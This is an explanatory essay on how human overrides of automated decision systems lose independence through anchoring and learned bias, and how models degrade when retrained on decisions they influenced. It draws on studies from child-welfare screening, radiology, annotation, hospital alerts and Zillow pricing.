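
Overrides are also useful when a system breaks down, and an average over normal operation can hide this benefit. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines such a breakdown at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County. The county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 in August 2016 and later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into it, often zeros in place of a family's real history. The researchers recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions.

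Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the true score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range. The workers' decisions therefore matched true scores they had not seen and also identified families who needed help. Calls that should have carried the highest-risk label went to investigation about equally often whatever score was displayed.

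Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They noticed these mainly at the top of the scale, where a label marked investigation as mandatory and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls with that label and 57 per cent of those that had received it by mistake.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because most overrides of a working algorithm may be mistakes even though the freedom to override prevents serious harm during a fault. If such faults are rare, the overrides that correct them will barely affect the yearly override rate, so a manager who tries to reduce overrides could lose the useful ones without noticing.

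De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two conditions that probably helped the hotline workers. The workers could still look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The study doesn't show whether people who started work after the score was introduced would have caught the same errors.

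## Are later overrides less independent of the system?

The hotline workers could catch faulty risk scores because they did not rely on the score alone. A reviewer is most useful as a check when her mistakes fall on different cases from the system's. Their judgements are statistically independent if someone who knows the truth about a case learns nothing about the reviewer's error from seeing the system's. The definition assumes the truth is known because two competent judges agree on most cases by both being right, and that agreement doesn't make their judgements dependent.

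Suppose the claims software gets 10 of every 100 claims wrong, and so does the clerk when she works alone. If their errors are independent, she will also be wrong on about one of the software's ten errors and could correct the other nine. If she is wrong on five of the ten, she could correct only the other five, even though her overall accuracy may still be 90 per cent.

This definition also covers shared errors that don't come from seeing the system's answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of question. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two error patterns had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper attributes this to the models having learned from the same news and public discussion as the forecasters. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, though one would expect it to rise if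 forecasters had started copying the models. A different mix of questions may account for the change. Claims software trained on clerks' past settlements would also share some of the clerks' errors from the start, so matching errors alone would not show that the software had influenced them.

### What shared errors cost

A standard formula gives the number of independent judgements that a group of reviewers is worth:

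effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters around its expected value. If each person's error has variance s², the average of n judgements has variance (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent judgements has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

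If the errors of 20 reviewers have a correlation r of 0.3, the effective number of independent reviewers is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 3. If the reviewers are clerks who each estimate the same repair and are typically off by £200, the average of their estimates would typically be off by about £116, compared with about £45 if their errors were independent. Hiring more clerks would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3. Reducing r to 0.05 would make the same 20 clerks equivalent to about ten independent ones.

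The formula assumes that everyone's errors are about the same size and that every pair is equally correlated. It also leaves out any bias that is the same on every claim. If all the clerks overpay by £100 every time, their average will be £100 too high however many clerks there are. The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no decisions.

When a clerk reviews the software's proposals, n is 2. The insurer has two opinions on each claim if the clerk's errors are independent of the software's. If she accepts every proposal, r is 1 and the insurer has only one opinion, even though the log records two names. An operator can become less independent by anchoring on the system's answer, by learning its patterns over months, or by reviewing only the cases it selects.

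### Anchoring on the displayed answer

Anchoring means starting from a figure or answer one has just seen and not moving far enough from it, as the clerk did when she cut £1,800 only to £1,500. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These gaps include both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

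Much of the other evidence comes from annotation, which means labelling data for research or for training models. Developers often have a model suggest the labels and ask people to review them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people recruited online. Participants read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes applied. The main set had 200 excerpts about Covid-19 in New York and 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by a language model, either GPT-4 or Llama, and others worked without suggestions.

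People who had not seen GPT-4's suggested labels chose only 40 per cent of them by majority, compared with 81 to 87 per cent among people who had seen them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. People who saw them found 19 excerpts in which somebody based a decision about vaccination on data, compared with four found by people who did not.

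Schroeder and colleagues then calculated how accurate GPT-4 would appear if a developer treated each set of human labels as the truth. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score for Llama's labels, which were also unchanged, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

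Part of this rise may reflect better labelling, since a suggestion can remind people of a theme they would have overlooked, and people working alone often disagreed about these excerpts. But the second set of labels can't show how much, because GPT-4 helped produce them. The insurer would have the same problem if it tested its software against settlements clerks reached with the software's figure on the screen.

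Agreement among reviewers becomes less informative too. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8 per cent without suggestions to as much as 38 per cent with them. Much of this agreement came from five people reading the same suggestion, so it is weaker evidence of reliable data than researchers usually take it to be. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) give the same warning in *Bias in the Loop*, citing earlier work which found that the errors of people who correct a machine's labels are more systematic than those of people who label from scratch.

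In their own experiment, the researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse-gas emissions, each supposedly extracted by an AI system from a table in a company report. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures and planted errors in them. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

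Everyone in this experiment worked with suggestions, so it can't separate errors that people missed because of the suggestion from errors they would have made anyway. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered questions about their views of AI a week beforehand, those with more favourable views let more wrong figures through, which is some evidence that the suggestions mattered. Half of all the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

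Experts seem to resist wrong suggestions better when they know the material well. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied 18 American medical graduates and senior medical students as they marked each phrase in hospital notes that named a medical concept and matched it to one of more than 400,000 standard terms. When the software marked the right phrase but matched it to the wrong term, the median clinician let 17 per cent of these errors stand. Individuals ranged from 8 per cent to 58 per cent, and those who accepted more errors had not been worse at the task beforehand.

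Clinicians sometimes accepted the same wrong suggestion. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which in this vocabulary means mental perseverance, and ten clinicians accepted it. If each clinician had an independent 17 per cent chance of accepting any wrong term, ten of them would almost never accept the same one. An average correction rate is therefore not enough to estimate how often a second or third reviewer would catch an error the first one missed.

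### Learning the system's habits

If the clerk writes down her own answer before seeing the software's, she can't anchor on it for that claim. But she has seen its answers to thousands of earlier claims, and her own judgment may have shifted toward them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested for this shift in experiments with 1,401 people in total.

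In the first experiment, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" for 53 per cent of them. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "sad" for 65 per cent of new sets. It exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. When they put the same three-point bias into otherwise accurate labels, the network's bias stayed at three points.

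Another 50 people then worked with the network for 300 trials. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. The answers they gave *before* seeing the network's also shifted. They had chosen "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before they started working with it, which rose to 50.7 per cent in the first of six blocks of trials and 61.4 per cent in the last. The average across the blocks was 56.3 per cent, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call large.

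People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant shift. The network's answers were more biased than a person's, but how the answers were labelled also mattered. When the researchers said the network's answers came from a person, people chose "sad" 55.3 per cent of the time in the last block, so they still picked up some of the bias, but less of it.

In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, again answering before they saw an algorithm's estimate. They did 30 trials with each of three algorithms, one of which overstated the figure by an average of 25 points. With this algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 points when they had worked alone, a small effect (0.28 standard deviations). Another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, for five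 blocks. Their estimates rose by an average of 5 points (0.72 standard deviations), which was still less than the algorithm's 25-point error, but their bias grew with more exposure.

People learned from good advice in the same way. An accurate algorithm cut the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They recognised the accurate algorithm's influence but underrated that of the biased one, which was just as strong by the researchers' measures. An operator may therefore be unable to tell which of her habits came from a system's mistakes.

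Learning a system's patterns can make an operator better at her job but a weaker check on that system. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, who reads ultrasound images of children whose kidneys are swollen by a blockage. She also oversaw a model that predicted how severe each case was. The model was in a silent trial, so the hospital recorded its predictions but did not use them to treat patients. Rickard still found that she could anticipate the predictions. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80 to 58 per cent.

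The hospital's researchers attribute the change to Rickard's exposure to the model. The evidence comes from one person, with no comparison group, and three more years of practice might have had a similar effect. If the researchers are right, her exposure to the model spared some children an unpleasant scan. But her agreement with the model is now weaker evidence that the model is correct, because she may have learned from it how to classify the images.

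Operators also learn where a system is reliable, and this can mislead them when it fails in an unexpected place. In the first part of Levy and colleagues' study, the software listed ten possible terms for each phrase a clinician highlighted. When the list contained the right term, clinicians searched beyond it for only 17 per cent of phrases. They searched further for more than 80 per cent of the difficult phrases for which the software normally had no right answer. For one group, the researchers removed the right term from some lists that would normally have included it. These clinicians searched further for 73 per cent of the affected phrases. They correctly annotated 53 per cent of the affected phrases, compared with 76 per cent in the other groups. Players in Bansal and colleagues' study had a similar problem when an update changed where their assistant made mistakes.

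### Reviewing what the system selects

An operator can judge every case she reviews independently and still leave many of the system's errors in place if the system determines which cases she reviews. An insurer with 10,000 claims might ask its clerks to check only the 2,000 with the lowest confidence scores from the software. Suppose the software gets 1,000 claims wrong, and 600 of these are among the 2,000. If the clerks catch 80 per cent of the errors they see, they correct 480, which is only 48 per cent of all the errors. The clerks never review the other 400 incorrect claims because the software gave them higher confidence scores.

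This kind of selection makes sense when the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because the clerks' limited attention then goes to the doubtful claims. It works badly when the software is confident about a type of claim that it handles wrongly. The clerks' overrides will then contain no examples of that type, and the clerks will get no practice in spotting it.

A system can direct attention in this way even when an operator is free to look at everything. In the second part of Levy and colleagues' study, the software marked about three-quarters of the medical concepts in advance, and clinicians had to find the rest. Clinicians who saw these markings found a median of 58 per cent of the remaining concepts, compared with 74 per cent for those who did not. Only three people worked without markings, so that comparison is weak by itself. But every clinician had worked without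 markings in the first part. From the first part to the second, the share of such concepts found fell by an average of 12 percentage points among those given markings and rose by 4 among the others.

The clinicians did not notice the change. All of those given markings said the markings had made it easier to find the remaining concepts. One wrote that they had double-checked for concepts the software had not marked, but they found only 37 per cent of them, down from 63 per cent. An insurer that asked its clerks whether they still looked beyond what the software highlighted might also get sincere but wrong answers.

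### How long the influence lasts

Anchoring requires a suggested answer, so it could end as soon as the operator works alone, but what she has learned from the system may stay with her. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this by taking the AI away. People diagnosed an invented disease from images of invented tissue samples, according to whether most cells were dark or light. The supposed AI system gave correct advice except on samples with 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light cells, where it was always wrong. The table gives the share of those samples that people misdiagnosed.

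| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 people | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 199 people | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 197 people | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 197 people | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

When the AI was no longer there, people who had worked with it still made its mistake at least three times as often as people who had not yet used it. They also tended to make the mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never advised them. This happened even though about 80 per cent of participants in the later experiment said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. Practising alone first did not protect people once they started using the AI, but they had practised on only about 50 images, so this is weak evidence about the hotline workers, who had years of experience. According to its title, a 2026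 follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings reduce the effect.

Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but they measured it straight after the AI-assisted phase, in the same session. Glickman and Sharot's third experiment also measured the effect only straight afterwards. They showed 50 people images of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which depicted white men. When asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six photographs, people chose a white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the images and 38 per cent of the time after. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot say it is not yet known how long the bias lasts. Schroeder's and Beck's experiments were also short, and neither tested people again without the suggestions. Levy's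 clinicians worked for about eight hours, but nobody tested them later either.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reviews what remains in people after they stop using AI. The longest interval it covers is two months, in a study by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI system corrected people's misconceptions about psychology through conversation. Two months later, these people still held fewer misconceptions than people who had a neutral conversation with the AI. So conversations designed to change people's beliefs can have effects that last two months, but deliberate correction is different from the gradual influence of an AI system's proposals at work.

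The review also covers medical trainees who reproduced an AI system's bias when they later worked alone, but were slightly more accurate than others on the kinds of cases the system had got right. The review points out that worse performance after people lose a tool doesn't prove that the tool changed them, because they may just be missing its help. Testing for a change requires comparing them with similar people who had a different history, as in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

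Hardly any study follows the same operators through successive retrained versions of a system, which is necessary to test whether later overrides are less independent. Yu and colleagues did not measure their code reviewers' errors, and Honeycutt and colleagues only pretended to update their systems. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on one group's answers and showed its output to another group, but did not retrain it on the second group's answers.

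An insurer could measure the change by asking its clerks, once a year, to settle a sample of claims without the software, and having experts establish the right payments. It could then compare the clerks' errors with the software's. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 in the first year and 0.4 in the second. The clerks may have begun to make the software's errors, or the software may have begun to make theirs because the insurer retrained it on their overrides. To find out which, the insurer would need to keep a copy of the first version and run it on both years' samples. The correlation between the clerks' errors and that version's should rise in the second year if the clerks have moved towards the software, and stay at about 0.2 if only the software has changed.

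## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it influenced?

If an insurer's clerks have begun to repeat some of its software's mistakes, retraining the software on their settlements teaches the next version that those mistakes are correct. Over repeated rounds of retraining, these errors could fade, level off or keep growing. Researchers have studied this mainly with simulations and mathematical models, because measuring the errors requires knowing the right answers, and an organisation that had those answers would train on them instead.

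### When an error becomes a label

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients in intensive care will die. If it wrongly marks a patient as terminally ill, doctors may move him to palliative care, which aims to keep him comfortable instead of curing him, and he may die as a result. His record then makes the prediction look correct. Retraining on such records makes the model more confident in its mistake, so it repeats the mistake with more patients and eventually predicts its own output instead of the patients' real risk. The paper calls this process *error amplification*.

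In their analysis, only a false alarm can change a label. The rule is:

- If a patient would have died anyway, the label is "died".
- If a patient would have survived and the model predicts survival, the label is "survived".
- If a patient would have survived and the model predicts death, the label becomes "died" with probability p and otherwise remains "survived".

The value of p is below 1 if staff sometimes ignore the model, or if some patients survive even though staff followed it. A similar p applies to the claims office. Suppose the software marks 90 honest claims as fraudulent. If the clerk refuses all 90, p is 1 and the next version trains on 90 honest claims labelled as fraud. If she overrides the software on 45 of them, p is 0.5.

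Adam and colleagues set p to 1 in nearly all their experiments. They describe this as a worst case in which the model makes the decisions alone, with no human to correct it. Their main results therefore show how the loop behaves once the operator has stopped checking, and are a poor guide to cases where someone still checks.

The study used real records of about 31,000 hospital stays and simulated the label changes. The first version of the model was trained on data up to 1998. The model was then updated with each year's data until 2019, and each version was tested on the following year's patients.

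The damage depended on how often the model raised false alarms. Developers usually set a threshold above which a risk score counts as a prediction of death, often the one with the best F1 score. On the hospital data, that threshold gave a false alarm for 19 per cent of the patients who would have survived. A stricter threshold, with a false alarm rate of 9 per cent, produced a better model on average in the years after 2002 because it put fewer wrong labels into each update.

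Model size also mattered, but only when many labels were wrong. Adam and colleagues compared five models, ranging from simple logistic regression to a neural network with four hidden layers. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, size made no clear difference. At 20 per cent, the largest network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because it could learn individual wrong labels that the simpler model could not fit. Without error amplification, the largest network outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data. Standard techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data substantially reduced the deterioration. All five models were tiny by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a large modern model would behave.

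In one experiment, Adam and colleagues compared a model that had a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent and partial correction (p = 0.5) with one that had a rate of 10 per cent and no correction (p = 1). Both put about the same number of wrong labels into the first update, but the model with partial correction then deteriorated considerably less. This is because random correction removes errors of every kind, including high-confidence ones, while the stricter threshold used to lower the false-alarm rate removes only borderline errors.

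This is encouraging for human oversight, since human corrections seem to help more than an equal reduction in the model's errors. But the experiment assumed that people correct errors at random, whereas they tend to miss the subtle ones. If the clerk always agrees when the software flags invoices from small rural garages as suspicious, p is 1 for those claims, even if it averages 0.5 overall. The software would learn that mistake as thoroughly as if nobody were checking.

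The effect of retraining more often depended on which data was used. Adam and colleagues compared many small updates with a few large ones on a dataset for predicting people's incomes. Frequency made no significant difference when each update used all the data collected so far, including the original clean records. When updates used only the most recent data, frequent ones did more harm once the clean records had dropped out. An insurer that retrains on the last twelve months of claims therefore runs a bigger risk than one that keeps its old files, although the old files may be less useful for estimating current repair prices.

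Methods for finding mislabelled examples did not help much. They work best when errors are random, whereas these wrong labels matched the model's predictions. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the methods Adam and colleagues tested found the corrupted labels better than chance. The most effective remedy on the hospital data was crudely discarding every new case that the model had marked as positive. For the insurer, this would mean learning about fraud only from cases that the software had not flagged.

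The loop is also hard to notice, because an insurer that tests the new version against its own contaminated records may see accuracy hold steady or improve. A silent trial before deployment can't reveal the problem either, since predictions that staff don't use can't affect the labels.

### When an alert changes the outcome

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, estimates the size of a related effect for CHARTwatch, a model that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. CHARTwatch has run on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers investigated whether the hospital should retrain the model on data collected since then.

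They were concerned about correct alerts. Suppose CHARTwatch warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, a doctor acts on the warning, and the patient recovers. The record then contains an alert and no deterioration. A model trained on that record learns that similar patients are safe, and may fail to warn about the next one.

This differs from an operator copying an error. The clerk who accepts £1,800 without looking puts a false answer into the data, which closer checking would have prevented. Checking would not change the doctor's entry, because the patient did recover. The record doesn't show what would have happened without the alert. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of predictions that affect what they predict, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call this kind of loop self-negating. If a patient dies because a model said he would, the loop is self-fulfilling. Adam and colleagues'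 definition of error amplification excludes self-negating loops, which need different remedies.

Colacci and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying the clinicians and reviewing the patients' charts to estimate how often an alert prevented a deterioration. They then retrained models under a range of assumptions about this rate. Their observations best matched the assumption that an alert prevents a deterioration about one time in ten.

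The damage was measured by the change in AUC. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The change was below 2 per cent at any single retraining, but it added up over successive ones. If each retraining lowered AUC by one percentage point, an AUC of 0.85 would fall to 0.80 after five.

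The estimate is more realistic than one that assumes full automation, because it starts from how clinicians responded, and they disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts. But the retraining was done on past data, and the hospital did not deploy a series of retrained versions. The result also depends on how staff behave, because the loop is self-negating. If doctors came to trust CHARTwatch more and acted on its alerts more effectively, more patients would recover and more of the training data would be misleading.

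Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to retrain without the patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate. This would also discard the real false alarms, and the model could learn from those cases to raise fewer.

When doctors trust a model more, its performance can decline, and the decline can also be harder to detect. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied how a hospital could detect that a model is getting worse. One approach is to judge the model only on patients who received no extra treatment, because the prediction did not alter their outcomes. But if doctors treat nearly every patient the model marks as high risk, hardly any untreated high-risk patients are left to test it on. Feng and colleagues used simulations to explore how too much trust in a model may delay the discovery that it has got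 worse.

In the same study, Feng and colleagues applied their method to a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery, using records that extended into the COVID-19 pandemic. The version that never changed set off their alarm during the pandemic, while a version they continually retrained stayed well calibrated, meaning its stated risks matched how often patients became ill. A hospital that never retrains its model, to avoid contamination, may end up with one that no longer fits its patients.

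### When confidence and reliance raise each other

Adam and colleagues hold p constant, so people in their analysis never become more or less inclined to follow the model. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, let people's reliance on the model change. Their analysis is the closest formal match to the idea that operators and a learning system could together shift toward greater deference.

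Zillow, an American property website, displays an estimated price for each home and a range showing how accurate the estimate is likely to be. Buyers and sellers adjust their own ideas of the price after seeing the estimate, and Zillow's algorithm then learns from the sale.

In the model, a person's final valuation is

(1 − α) × own estimate + α × the algorithm's price,

where α is reliance, from 0 for ignoring the algorithm to 1 for copying it. People set α by comparing how accurate the two sources seem to be. If s is the typical error of their own estimates and t is the error that the website reports for its algorithm, then

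α = s² / (s² + t²).

This is the standard way to combine two independent estimates, and it would be sensible if t were correct. But the website calculates t by comparing its prices with sale prices, because nobody can observe a home's true value. When people rely on the algorithm, sale prices move towards its prices and the gap shrinks. Apart from a small term, the reported error becomes (1 − α) × t₀, where t₀ is the error the website measured before it showed anyone its prices.

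In Malik and Manzoor's example, homes are worth about $1 million, people's own estimates are typically off by $10,000, and the algorithm's reported error starts at $20,000.

| Stage | Reliance (α) | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone sees the prices | 0 | $20,000 |
| After the first round | 0.20 | $16,000 |
| After the second | 0.28 | $14,400 |
| After the third | 0.33 | $13,500 |
| In the long run | 0.50 | $10,000 |

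The algorithm's real error stays at about $18,700, but its reported error has halved and people give its price as much weight as their own judgement.

According to the model's formulas, the typical gap between a home's sale price and its true value rises from about $4,100 without the algorithm to about $9,600 in the long run with it. Without the algorithm, bargaining and waiting for offers cancel out most of people's individual errors, but the market can't cancel an error that everybody takes from the same website. Errors are unrelated from one home to the next, so the loop makes prices more random without pushing them all up or down.

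The loop does not always stop halfway. Combining the two formulas shows that reliance can settle only where α = 1 or where

α(1 − α) = s² / t₀².

The left side is never more than one quarter, so the second solution exists only if t₀ is at least twice s. If the algorithm starts out more accurate than that, with t₀ below 2s, reliance rises to 1. Every home then sells at the algorithm's price, and the reported error is zero whatever the real error is. A more accurate algorithm can therefore lead to a worse feedback loop, because people have a good reason to rely on it at the start.

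These results depend on the strong assumptions that people take the reported error at face value, everyone uses the website, and the company does nothing to correct its figures. Malik and Manzoor show that the spiral stops if people know the algorithm's true error, although some overconfidence can remain in the reported figure. The spiral is also milder if only some people use the algorithm. They add that the company has little reason to fix the problem, because a small reported error makes its site look more useful.

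They tested the components of the model on Zillow data, but not the spiral itself. Using changes to Zillow's algorithm as a natural experiment, they found that raising a home's displayed price by $10,000 raised its expected sale price by about $1,500, a reliance of 15 per cent. Reliance also varied with the width of the displayed range. Selling a home for $10,000 more raised the displayed prices of about 25 similar homes by $2,000 or more. Displayed prices and sale prices therefore affect each other, but reliance was far below 100 per cent, and the study does not show that it was rising.

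Malik and Manzoor also point to Zillow's major update in June 2021. The average error fell from 4.4 to 3.4 per cent, but the displayed range became wider, as it would if the earlier range had been too narrow. They say this makes overconfidence plausible but does not confirm their model.

The claims office differs from home sales in ways that could strengthen or weaken the loop. A home seller who copies a bad price risks her own money, and a buyer may refuse to pay it. A customer will complain if the insurer pays too little, but probably not if it pays too much. On the other hand, a clerk rarely sees a figure for the software's accuracy. Her manager does, and may tell the clerks that the software's figures are within £50 of the final settlement on average. That average partly measures the clerks' deference if they saw the software's figures before settling, as with the labels GPT-4 suggested.

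Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, reached a similar result for simple prediction models by varying how often people used a prediction and how closely they followed it. When people always used the predictions and followed them exactly, the gap between predictions and labels shrank towards zero. When they used one prediction in ten, the gap stayed about the same. When they always used the predictions but departed from them widely and at random, it grew. A shrinking gap usually means that a model is improving, but these experiments, which used only artificial data, show that it can also mean the model is training on its own predictions.

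### Clicks on what the system chose to show

Recommender systems, which suggest films, music or products, have run loops of this kind for much longer than most decision software. A streaming service shows a viewer a list of films, she picks one, and her choice affects what the service recommends next. It's hard to tell whether she picked the film because she likes that sort of film or because it was at the top of the list.

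Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user chose one item at a time by weighing how much she expected to like it against its place in the list. By their formula, a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if she expected to like it more than six times as much. They ran several common recommendation methods, both trained once and retrained at every step on all the choices so far. They compared these with random recommendations and an ideal system that knew each user's tastes.

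Retraining the system on choices it had influenced made users' choices more alike without making the users better off, and the effect grew with more rounds of retraining. Users who benefited less from the system had also become more like the others, which suggests that it drew people with unusual tastes towards choices that did not suit them.

Part of this result depends on how similarity is measured. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the person whose tastes the algorithm estimated to be closest, and those estimates changed every time it retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) repeated the comparison with pairs based on users' true tastes, which stay fixed. Every recommender made users more alike than the ideal system did by Chaney and colleagues' measure, but the results differed by the other measure. Both measures are reasonable, so the claim that retraining makes everybody's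 behaviour converge is weaker than the original paper's title suggests.

Malik and Manzoor cite Jiang and colleagues (2019) among those who found that feedback loops limit an algorithm's ability to learn from its errors. Adam and colleagues cite Mansoury and colleagues (2020) for the finding that recommenders can make popular items more popular, reduce variety and shift users' preferences. Adam and colleagues also describe an analysis by Sinha and colleagues, who tried to separate users' own opinions of items from the recommender's influence on their ratings. That influence was stronger in datasets built up over a long time with a recommender in place from the start. The analysis uses real ratings, but it relies on a statistical estimate of how people would have rated items without the recommender.

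Overrides, like clicks, record choices made under the system's influence. An item at the top of a list is more likely to be clicked, just as a figure already filled in on the clerk's screen is more likely to be accepted. The service doesn't find out that people would have liked a film it never shows, just as an insurer doesn't learn about errors in claims that nobody reviews.

The comparison fails in other respects. A viewer chooses for herself, so there is usually no correct answer for her to miss and no detection rate to calculate. The clerk is supposed to find errors on somebody else's behalf, and if she wrongly accepts the software's figure, a wrong payment goes out. She can also enter a sum the software never proposed, whereas a viewer can only choose from the catalogue. If fewer overrides make claims settlements more alike, that may even be an improvement, since similar claims should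 get similar payments. Recommender studies are therefore good evidence that retraining can reinforce a system's earlier choices, but they provide little evidence about whether operators become worse at catching errors.

### What keeps a loop stable

A feedback loop can continue forever without running out of control. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out how far it can drift when people keep supplying some of the labels themselves. In their example, users of a photo-tagging model tag m new photos by hand each round and let the model tag another k. The developer then adds all of these photos to the training data and trains a new version.

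They ask how much a countable skew, such as the share of healthcare workers tagged as nurses, can grow. Let δ be the most that a newly trained model adds to the skew already in its data. Under their assumptions, the total added skew never exceeds

δ × (m + k) / m.

The formula follows from the long run, when nearly all the data come from the loop. If the model's output has an added skew of b, the training data as a whole have an added skew of b × k / (m + k), because the hand-tagged photos have none. Training on these data adds another δ, and once the loop has settled, the total must equal b. Solving for b gives the formula.

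The skew can reach twice δ if people label half of the new cases independently, five times δ if they label a fifth, and a hundred times δ if they label one in a hundred. The skew can therefore grow when operators stop checking, because an acceptance that the clerk did not check counts in the formula as one of the k cases labelled by the model, even though the log records the decision as hers. An insurer might believe that people labelled all its claims when they labelled only a tenth.

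The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses, with nothing in the picture to tell them apart. If two-thirds of them are nurses, a model that always gives the likeliest answer will tag them all as nurses, and the next training set will contain too many nurses. A model that chooses at random, with a two-thirds chance of answering "nurse", will make more mistakes on individual photos but keep the proportions right.

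Their experiments showed both slow and fast drift. In one, half the images in a set of animals and vehicles were dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80 per cent of the new images, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its overall accuracy had improved because it had more data. In another, a model described people in photos of activities such as cooking. About 70 per cent of the people in the relevant photos were women, but the first version of the model labelled 90 per cent as women. After 16 rounds, that share had reached 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels, and 95 per cent when it supplied half.

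Taori and Hashimoto also stabilised a text-generating model by training it for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data. Memorising helped to preserve the overall mix of the training data, but it made the model much worse at predicting new text. This is compatible with Adam and colleagues' finding that their larger networks did worse because they could memorise wrong labels, since the two results concern different kinds of damage. An insurer could not rely on training for longer, because it needs the right answer on each claim as well as the right proportion of refusals.

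The formula also assumes that the model has not influenced people's labels and that those labels cover a random selection of cases. A clerk's overrides meet neither condition, because she has seen the software's figure and overrides it only when she notices something wrong.

In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) study how good people's decisions are when they see the answer of a model of a given quality before giving their own. If people improve on the model's answers, a new version trained on their decisions will be better than the old one, and so on until they can no longer improve on it. If people make the answers worse, each version will be worse than the last. In both cases the process stops when people's decisions are as good as the model's, but these decisions may still be well below the best possible result. A company that measures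 its model only against its staff's decisions can't tell whether the model is getting better or worse.

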